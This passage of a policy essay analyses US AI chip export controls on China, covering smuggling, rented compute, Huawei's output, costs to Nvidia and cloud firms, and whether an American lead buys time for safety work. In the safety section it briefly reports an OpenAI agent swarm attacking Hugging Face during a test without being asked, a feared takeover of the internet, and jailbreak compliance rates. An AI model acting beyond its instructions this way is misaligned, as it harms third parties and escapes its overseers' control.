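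Nanos and colleagues supported their figure with public trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Differences in recording explain part of the gap. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The analysts inferred that many were AI servers because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000. They valued the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* contains a similar comparison for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce such gaps,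 but trade statistics cannot be used to identify the chips in the servers.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* said the chips diverted in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent. Court cases probably cover only a small part of the smuggling, but the larger problem is that this percentage compares smuggling with Nvidia's sales rather than with China's computing power. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, but that can still be a third of what China has.

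### Chips rented abroad

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how renting and smuggling can overlap. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, also lists university purchases among the active routes into China.

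Unlike smuggling, renting was generally legal until the Remote Access Rule took effect in November 2026. That month, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. The share rises to a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because such training needs many chips working closely together and the rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. These numbers are far from settled, since in April ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half.

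The models provide some evidence that their developers used these chips. A model's weights retain traces of how its developers set up the training hardware. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined models from four Chinese developers and found traces of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. The models he examined included DeepSeek's V4 models and Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI. The traces cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a data centre in Malaysia, so they do not prove that anyone broke the law.

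Patel and colleagues point out that renting has one advantage for the United States, because the government can watch what Chinese developers do on the chips and cut off their access almost at once. It can do neither with Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. This also matters for safety, because any rule about dangerous training runs depends on somebody being able to see where they take place.

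### Why few H200s arrived

The United States began allowing sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but by the following July almost none had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "very few" shipments and called the quantity "trivial". By then, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

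Deliveries picked up later but stayed small. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November. In March, the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) had calculated that the new rule could allow up to a million.

Licensing cannot have been the only obstacle to H200 sales, since the United States had already granted licences. Chinese officials were steering companies away from the chip, and Epoch AI notes that China had already restricted imports of the H20 in 2025. The American tariff and testing requirement also made the H200 more expensive and slower to get. Kessler's testimony doesn't show how much each government contributed.

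Beijing was discouraging legal imports while Chinese companies rented and smuggled better chips. This may be because developers want the best chips they can get this year, while the government also wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers.

### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026, measured in AI compute, will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. Huawei's output this year depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If it could use only memory made in China, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

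SemiAnalysis' earlier *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* seems to contradict this, but its estimate is for dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and an AI chip also needs memory. It argued that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, could supply a large domestic market. SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, but without enough memory, China could still have few finished chips.

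Huawei's finished chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as an Nvidia H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease towards 2030 but thinks Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's, mainly because Huawei cannot get the densest manufacturing processes.

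Satellite images of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, suggest a gap of similar size. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. However, Huawei may be speeding up. It has announced that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in early 2027, about nine months ahead of plan.

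### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute range from about 2:1 to 16:1 because they compare different things. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's research note, gives each country's share of the compute used for the most advanced AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* compares investment. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, add up the electrical capacity of data centres, many of which also do ordinary computing. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a career-advice non-profit, gives the highest ratio. ServerNews gives the same ratio and specifies that it refers to compute for training.

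| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW to 24 GW, or 2.3 to 1 |
| MUFG | Share of frontier AI compute, 2025–26 | 75% to 15%, or 5 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Scale of AI investment | Between 5 to 1 and 7 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power | 16 to 1 |

China does best on buildings and electricity and worst on chips for training, as one would expect if chips were its main shortage.

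China probably has between 10 and 14 percent of world compute. The higher figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an earlier estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide. The lower figure is a rough calculation from newer data. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, only three of them in China, had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of world compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million. The Institute for Progress puts China's compute at 4.6 million, which would be about 10 percent of that total.

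The gap between Chinese and American models looks much smaller. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. This figure measures how long Chinese developers take to match a published American result, but not what their models cost to run or how many people each company can serve, which also depend on compute. It may also understate how far behind developers are if they prepare their models for well-known tests. American and British evaluators found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest American models on cyber tasks.

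The gap looks smaller still on Arena, a commonly used website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The Next Web (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March 2026. A lead of 39 points corresponds to winning about 56 percent of direct comparisons. News reports often describe it as a lead of less than 3 percent, which means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Arena also measures which answers people like, so two models with similar scores may differ greatly at long programming tasks or at breaking into a computer system.

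The alleged distillation of American models by Chinese developers may help explain why a 16-fold advantage in compute does not produce a longer lead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) relays an Institute for Progress estimate that the lead would be about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. China denies that its developers copy American models in this way. The 13-month figure comes from a model of how compute turns into ability, and nobody has observed a world without distillation.

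### More open models, more work on efficiency

The most detailed study of how Chinese developers reacted to the controls is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026). They argue that American restrictions made open-weight models more attractive in China, because a developer who has the weights can run and change a model without depending on a foreign company. Their main evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of a project to work on themselves, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision of the export rules in December 2024.

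Around these events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the China-associated group and by 0.012 in the US-associated group. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other software, which helps rule out the possibility that Chinese programmers were just using GitHub more. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted chips.

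The study's method of assigning forks to countries has a serious weakness. GitHub's event records don't include a user's location, so Jin and colleagues used the time of day, counting forks from midnight until just before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's own records are, the Chinese group also includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. The longer window alone would not explain the result, because an even rise around the clock would give the 18-hour group three times the increase of the six-hour group, and the measured ratio is about 12. But the forks counted as Chinese may partly reflect European or Indian interest in language models.

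Another problem is that DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within the five weeks after the December revision. A popular new Chinese model could by itself have made Chinese programmers copy more code. Forking rose around the American announcements, but the study can't show that the announcements caused the rise, or that anyone who copied a project went on to build something with it.

Jin and colleagues also found more Chinese research on doing AI with less compute, such as shrinking models, running them on phones, and adapting them by changing only a few weights. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints from 2022 to 2025 for related terms and tracked the difference between Chinese and American output from the third quarter of 2022, just before the first chip rule. Researchers short of chips would be expected to do more of this work. But the study compared numbers of papers,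 and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly, so the difference could widen on almost any topic. The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the shift had already begun.

If efficiency keeps improving, it will also affect safety rules that use compute thresholds. Developers will be able to stay under a threshold while building models as capable as ones that once exceeded it.

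### Do the controls bind?

People who favour the controls think China would be closer to the American frontier, or level with it, if it could buy chips freely. Prices support their argument well. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and few buyers would pay that if Huawei's chips were as good and as easy to get. When the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in 2025, grey-market demand appeared to fall, which suggests the ban had been holding back companies that wanted to buy legally.

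The controls are only part of the reason for the compute gap. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even without the controls, they could not have matched American spending on chips.

Critics of the controls believe that restrictions push China to develop its own chips and better software. Gupta and colleagues made the software argument in 2024. Patel and colleagues argue more narrowly that Chinese companies that can rent Nvidia chips abroad have slightly less reason to use domestic ones. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that American restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. But self-reliance was already a national priority in China's Five-Year Plan of 2016, so the controls may have sped up a policy that would have gone ahead anyway.

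Chinese developers publish many of their methods for training models more efficiently, and American developers can use them on far more chips. So a better training method helps China catch up only if American companies don't adopt it or if extra compute brings them little benefit.

Both sides could be right, since the controls may hold developers back in the 2020s and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. The first effect is easier to see on present evidence, because Huawei remains far behind Nvidia and Chinese developers go to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips.

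The controls' effect on Chinese AI developers is hard to isolate because the rules apply to the whole country, leaving no similar Chinese developers exempt, and no other country with a comparable AI industry can show what would have happened in China without them. Comparing developers before and after the controls is also difficult because the first chip rule came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed what AI companies everywhere were trying to build, and because Chinese developers bought chips ahead of expected bans. If they also trained their models on the outputs of American models, the quality of their models is a poor guide to how much compute they had.

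Comparing Chinese companies could provide better evidence. Some depend heavily on chips rented abroad, and the Remote Access Rule threatens that supply from February 2027. If those companies fall behind Chinese competitors that have their own chips, compute was holding them back. If they keep pace by moving to Huawei's chips or by training more efficiently, the critics have a stronger case. Other useful evidence would be how much compute Chinese and American developers need to reach the same score without distillation, and whether Huawei's orders rise when the United States tightens its rules and fall when it relaxes them.

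## How have the controls affected chipmakers and AI developers in the United States?

The controls have cost American chipmakers billions of dollars in sales to China, but demand elsewhere has grown so fast that Nvidia still doubled its revenue in the year to October 2026. AI developers in the United States may have benefited, because they can buy some of the chips that would otherwise have gone to China. The effect on cloud companies, which rent out computing power, is the hardest to judge because the rule that matters most to them only took effect in November 2026.

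### Nvidia's losses in China

Nvidia's clearest loss began in April 2025, when the government started requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and parts that it had made or ordered but no longer expected to sell. It was also unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the next quarter. AMD, its main American competitor, took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China.

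The government granted some H20 licences that August, but few sales followed. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts these sales at about $60 million.

Nvidia's executive bonus plan gives another indication of the size of the loss. After the H20 restrictions, the plan's top revenue goal fell automatically from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to The Energy Mag (2026). Nvidia's own figures imply a loss close to that $30 billion, since $2.5 billion in the first quarter and $8 billion in each of the other three would total $26.5 billion. Actual revenue was $215.9 billion, $85 billion more than the year before. This exceeded both the original and the reduced goal, and the executives received the maximum payout.

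China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen steadily. Nvidia's annual reports put it at about 26 percent in the year to January 2022, before the first chip rule, and 13 percent in the year to January 2025. In the following year it was 9 percent, or $19.7 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Reported sales to China rose in dollars over the same period, but their share fell because sales elsewhere rose much faster.

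The last figure is not quite comparable with the others, because Nvidia changed its method during the year. It now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, instead of the country it ships to. Sales to a Chinese company for a data centre in Malaysia therefore count towards China, while sales to a Taiwanese server maker that supplies a Chinese company count towards Taiwan. Neither method shows how many chips end up in China.

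By the quarter from August to October 2026, Nvidia's results depended little on China. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors to China. It reported $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but would have exceeded the top of its forecast without them. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China and that its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

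An American decision clearly caused the write-off of April 2025, but the weak sales since then are due at least as much to the Chinese government, which discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200, as to American rules.

The Remote Access Rule could cost Nvidia much more, because it restricts sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The investment bank Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, or 10 to 14 percent of what Nvidia would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Kress replied that the rule would not reduce revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. She was speaking a week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and had reason to reassure investors, but a company can be sued for misleading them, so her answer deserves some weight.

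### Companies that make chip equipment

Companies that make chipmaking machines depend on China far more than Nvidia does. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest in the United States, each got roughly 40 percent of their revenue from China in financial year 2024. Chinese factories were buying machines for making older types of chip, which the American rules mostly allow, and stocking up in case the rules tightened.

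Sales in 2024 are a poor guide to the cost of the controls because fear of future restrictions can raise an equipment maker's sales for a year or two and lower them afterwards. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes how often people argue about this industry without any real-world data.

### Two studies of earlier controls

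Two studies of how earlier controls affected American companies seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compares American suppliers that could no longer sell certain technologies to particular Chinese firms with companies that had not lost customers in this way.

The affected suppliers stopped selling to the Chinese firms, as the government intended, but had trouble finding new customers at home or in friendly countries. Around the announcements, their share prices fell about 2.5 percent relative to what would be expected from the overall market's movements. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the suppliers lost $130 billion in market value in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called the Crosignani study the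 only prominent one at the time to have measured the cost to the American chip industry.

The other study, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, covers thirty semiconductor firms and finds that recent controls had no impact on their innovation. It dates the current period of restrictions to May 2019, when BIS limited exports to the Chinese company Huawei.

Both findings can be right because they concern different outcomes and different companies. A share price falls when investors expect lower profits, even if the company doesn't change its plans. Managers who lose a customer can protect their research budget by cutting something else, such as share buybacks or hiring. The New York study covers suppliers that had lost specific customers, whereas a sample of semiconductor firms can include some that sold little to those customers or soon found others.

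Each result also has a weakness. Share prices around an announcement reflect investors' fears, which may not have come true. With only thirty firms, a study can easily miss a moderate effect, so CSIS's result is better evidence against a large fall in innovation than against a small one.

Both studies concern earlier restrictions and provide little evidence about the effects of the H20 ban or the Remote Access Rule. Suppliers in the New York study struggled to replace their Chinese customers, whereas Nvidia in 2026 has buyers waiting. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia's position would become more like theirs.

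### Does losing China starve research?

Opponents of the controls often argue that lost sales in China leave American chipmakers less money for research, so their next chips will be worse and the United States will lose the lead that the controls were supposed to protect. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* makes a version of this argument and warns that lost market share could weaken American competitiveness over time.

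Nvidia's spending on research and development rose from about $13 billion to more than $18 billion in the year of the H20 ban. It fell from 9.9 percent of revenue to 8.6 percent because revenue grew faster, by 65 percent. In the latest quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. Some of the money from additional sales in China would probably have gone to shareholders as well.

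The argument is more plausible for companies that earn a large part of their profit in China and cannot easily replace it. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimates the cost of a sudden and complete break in the chip trade with China. ITIF is a think tank that favours minimal controls. In the report's model, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, about an eighth of the $631 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2024.

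That scenario is far from current policy, which still allows American companies to sell China most ordinary chips. In the model, competitors also take over nearly all the lost sales, with South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gaining a combined $62 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. This is unrealistic for AI chips because the foreign direct product rule also stops many foreign companies from selling them to China. The estimate is more useful for judging the risk of extending the controls to ordinary chips than for measuring what the AI chip rules have cost.

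The longer-term worry is that Huawei will grow in a protected home market and then compete abroad. This is harder to dismiss, and Nvidia's current research budget is not evidence against it.

### Do the withheld chips go to American developers?

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, don't sell chips, so the controls cost them little directly. They could benefit if chips that China cannot buy go to them instead. The January 2026 conditions on American supply are based on this idea, which is true only in some circumstances.

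If the companies that manufacture Nvidia's processors and memory are already working at full capacity, a chip made for China uses materials and factory time that could have gone into a chip for someone else. Supply seems to have been this tight since at least late 2025. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, reported that cloud capacity had sold out and that customers were fully using even older generations of Nvidia's chips, according to TrendForce. An H200 that China did not get would therefore probably have gone to another customer.

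Memory still seems to be scarce. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because it committed to buying memory for the coming years, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

In such a market, the Remote Access Rule cannot both give American buyers the full benefit that its supporters count and cause Nvidia the full loss that its opponents count. Jefferies values the affected chips at $44 billion to $62 billion. If that estimate is right and other customers take the chips, as Kress says they will, those customers get that many extra chips and Nvidia loses nothing. If nobody else wants the chips, Nvidia loses the revenue and American developers gain nothing.

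American developers would get only some of any chips that the controls free up. Customers with headquarters in the United States provided about 69 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, and some of those customers were server makers that sell to other countries. Chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent in Singapore might go to a bank in Japan or a government in the Gulf.

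Export bans sometimes don't benefit other buyers. By the time of the H20 ban, Nvidia had already made or ordered billions of dollars' worth of the chip, which was designed to have limited computing power, and it wrote off the stock. A ban can free factory capacity if it comes before production, but a later ban may only leave unsold chips. This timing matters because Nvidia has sometimes had to order more than a year ahead, according to its annual report.

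Beijing may have produced a similar result with the H200. The Vanguard USA cites a November Reuters report that about 600,000 of these chips were stuck in Hong Kong because China would not approve large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China that quarter, which would mean only $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sales yet, or the reported number may be too high. If the number is right, about 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute is idle, and neither Chinese nor American developers can use it.

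Extra chips are of little use to a developer that has nowhere to run them. Nvidia warns that a shortage of data centres, electricity or capital could delay its customers' projects. Over several years, manufacturers can also adjust how many factories they build, and a lasting ban on sales to China might lead them to build fewer. The benefit to American developers is therefore greatest in the short term.

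Moving chips from Chinese to American developers changes who develops AI without reducing the amount of development, and the chip rules do not require American buyers to do any safety testing.

### Cloud companies and the Remote Access Rule

The November 2026 rule both hurts and helps American cloud companies. They need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers from data centres abroad, though they could in principle move some of those customers to data centres in the United States. They are also exempt from the new chip licences in Malaysia and four other countries, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

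No American cloud company appears to have published figures on contracts that the rule has delayed or cancelled, or on the cost of complying with it. It may be too early for such figures, since the deadline for existing operators is not until February 2027. WilmerHale notes that shipments already in transit when the rule came out could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. The first large effects would therefore appear in company results during 2027.

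The work companies must do is clearer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, besides making checks, suppliers must warn recipients that a later change of use may require a licence, even when the shipment itself needs none. The rule also does not exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American technology.

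Cloud companies may find it hardest to determine who ultimately benefits from their computing, one of the questions listed in Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Large companies already have staff for such checks and can spread the cost over many customers, but a small one may find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including customers the rule would allow.

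Host countries are adding their own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China has promised unspecified countermeasures to the rule, which may also hurt American companies with other business in China.

Specialised companies that rent out AI chips may be more exposed to the loss of Chinese customers than Amazon or Microsoft, because they have fewer other sources of income. Nvidia shares some of this risk because it has conditional agreements worth up to $32 billion with such companies. The agreements depend partly on whether the companies can finance their equipment and get it running, and a company that loses Chinese customers may find it harder to borrow.

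### Who has reason to lobby

Many of the figures in this debate come from people with an interest in the answer.

| Estimate | Who made it | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion of H20 sales lost in one quarter | Nvidia | Sells the chips |
| No revenue lost to the Remote Access Rule | Nvidia | Wants to keep investors' confidence |
| $44 billion to $62 billion lost to the same rule | Jefferies | Sells advice to investors |
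| $77 billion lost in a full break with China | ITIF | Receives some funding from technology companies |
| $130 billion fall in suppliers' market value | New York Fed economists | No obvious commercial interest |
| No effect on innovation | CSIS | Receives some funding from companies |

A company with a financial interest in the controls can still estimate their effects accurately. Nvidia's charge on its H20 chips appears in its financial statements, which outside auditors check, while its forecasts of lost sales depend on its own view of what Chinese customers would have bought.

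From these figures, equipment makers appear to have the strongest immediate reason to oppose tighter controls. Nvidia can replace its Chinese sales for now, so its heavy lobbying to keep them is probably meant to protect its future market. Three direct customers provided 36 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter, and Chinese buyers would make it less dependent on them. Nvidia also warns in its annual report that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source AI on competitors' chips. This is more likely if Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips.

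Nvidia may now lobby more cautiously. In November its board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Beijing researcher who thought this could lead the company to restrict itself. But Libnanews reports that the board reinstated Huang on 22 November, so the change may not last.

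Cloud companies have more reason to fight over exemptions and paperwork than to oppose the controls altogether. Model developers have the most reason to support the controls, which slow their Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American developers. But these groups overlap. Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in the year to January 2026, and some of that money went to AI developers that buy its chips. Google and Amazon rent out computing power, develop models and design their own chips, so either could reasonably argue for or against the controls.

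## Can a lead over China buy time for safety work?

A lead over China can give American developers time for safety work, but the present lead of roughly half a year is much shorter than the best-known supporter of this idea wants. The idea is the strongest safety argument for chip controls, and it gives people who worry mainly about accidents and loss of control a reason to hold China back.

### The argument for a lead

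Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the plainest version of the argument in an interview with Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*. It has four steps:

1. Evenly matched rivals cut corners on safety, because neither can afford to slow down.
2. Access to AI chips largely decides which country leads.
3. Export controls preserve or widen the American lead.
4. The leader can spend part of its lead on safety and still stay ahead.

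Amodei told Schneider that if the United States and China were nearly even in AI, both would rationally keep developing it because it has so much economic and military value. Companies in one country can avoid such a race because a law binds all of them at once, but nothing comparable binds the two countries. He agreed with opponents of American safety laws that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. His solution was for the United States to have a large enough lead that it could slow down and still stay ahead.

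Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that governments in a close race may be reluctant to regulate and that companies may release models without proper testing. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. American models complied with 8 percent. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they don't show that a close race is the reason.

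Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot replace compute, because developers need compute to run the experiments that produce them. As AI models do more of this research themselves, an advantage in chips should compound.

Amodei thinks the United States can stay ahead of China by speeding up its own development or by slowing China's. Speeding up makes dangerous systems arrive sooner and gives developers less time to be careful. Slowing China widens the gap without that drawback. He was tentative about the whole plan and told Schneider that it "may be futile".

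In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He argued that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. By "pacing" he meant that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it.

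The essay makes chip controls part of this plan. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that they should keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he called for measures against unauthorised distillation.

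He now took a stricter view of remote access than he had in 2025, when it concerned him less than chip sales because a provider can cut off a remote user at once. The Remote Access Rule came two months after the essay and did part of what he wanted.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its normal speed, while the follower continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so it lasts for

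T = L / (1 − r)

In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would normally make in rT months, so it reaches its new level of capability T − rT months late. This delay equals L, so the leader can never gain a delay longer than its lead.

If the leader is four months ahead and slows to half speed, its lead lasts eight months. In that time it makes four months' worth of progress and gains four months for safety work. A gentler slowdown gains the same amount of time. At three quarters of normal speed, the lead lasts 16 months, but the leader still gains only four months for safety work.

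| Lead | Time until the lead is gone, at half speed | Most delay the leader can gain | Delay from spending a quarter of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 6.5 months | 13 months | 6.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 24 months | 6 months |

Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. China currently lags the US by about six and a half months. Using that entire lead for safety work would provide about half of one extra year. It would also leave the two countries level just as the most dangerous systems arrived, which is the situation the plan is supposed to prevent.

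His example in the 2025 interview was more cautious. He imagined the United States having a two-year lead and spending six months, a quarter of it, on safety. A quarter of today's lead is about seven weeks. The Cipher Brief opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the lead at only two to three months, a quarter of which is less than a month.

In its May paper, Anthropic hoped that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be about enough for Amodei's year or two if the United States used all of it, which explains why Anthropic wants a larger lead.

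Chips alone would probably not produce a lead at the upper end of that range. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-fold American advantage in compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months. At that rate, a 24-month lead would require about 167 times as much compute as China has.

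The same rate gives a rough estimate of how much individual controls add to the American lead. If the Remote Access Rule removed the third of China's compute for advanced training that is rented, and nothing replaced it, the lead would grow by about two months. The title of ChinaTalk's November article on the rule gives six months, so even people who follow the subject closely can differ threefold on how much time a control gains. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is also more optimistic about chips, and estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. These estimates all assume that more compute will keep improving AI's abilities as it has in the past, which may change if AI does most of the research.

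### If China slows down too

The formula assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed while American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, copy methods that American developers have proven, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without this help.

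If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and should slow down as well. If the follower's speed falls to a fraction f of normal, still above the leader's fraction r, the lead lasts L/(f − r) months and the leader gains a delay of (1 − r) times that. For example, if the United States has a lead of 6.5 months and slows to half speed while China slows to three quarters, the lead lasts 26 months and the delay is 13 months, twice the limit if China kept its normal speed. If both slow down equally, the lead never runs out.

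The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, since nobody has observed American developers slowing down together. Chinese developers might also respond to a slowdown by doing more original research. But their response could matter as much as the size of the lead, and Amodei's extra year may be possible without a longer lead.

ChinaTalk also compares ways for developers to slow down. If American developers finished new models as usual but held them back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might not narrow. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the lead more. But because ability rises with each doubling of compute, an American developer that gave up half its chips would lose only about three months of its lead, by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

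Distillation is usually an objection to the argument that a lead buys time, because it shortens the lead. American developers are trying to stop it, partly by hiding their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will be enough for programming, because users still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. If the defences work, the lead should grow. But Chinese developers will also depend less on American progress, so each month of American slowdown will shrink the lead by more than it does now.

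### The race model

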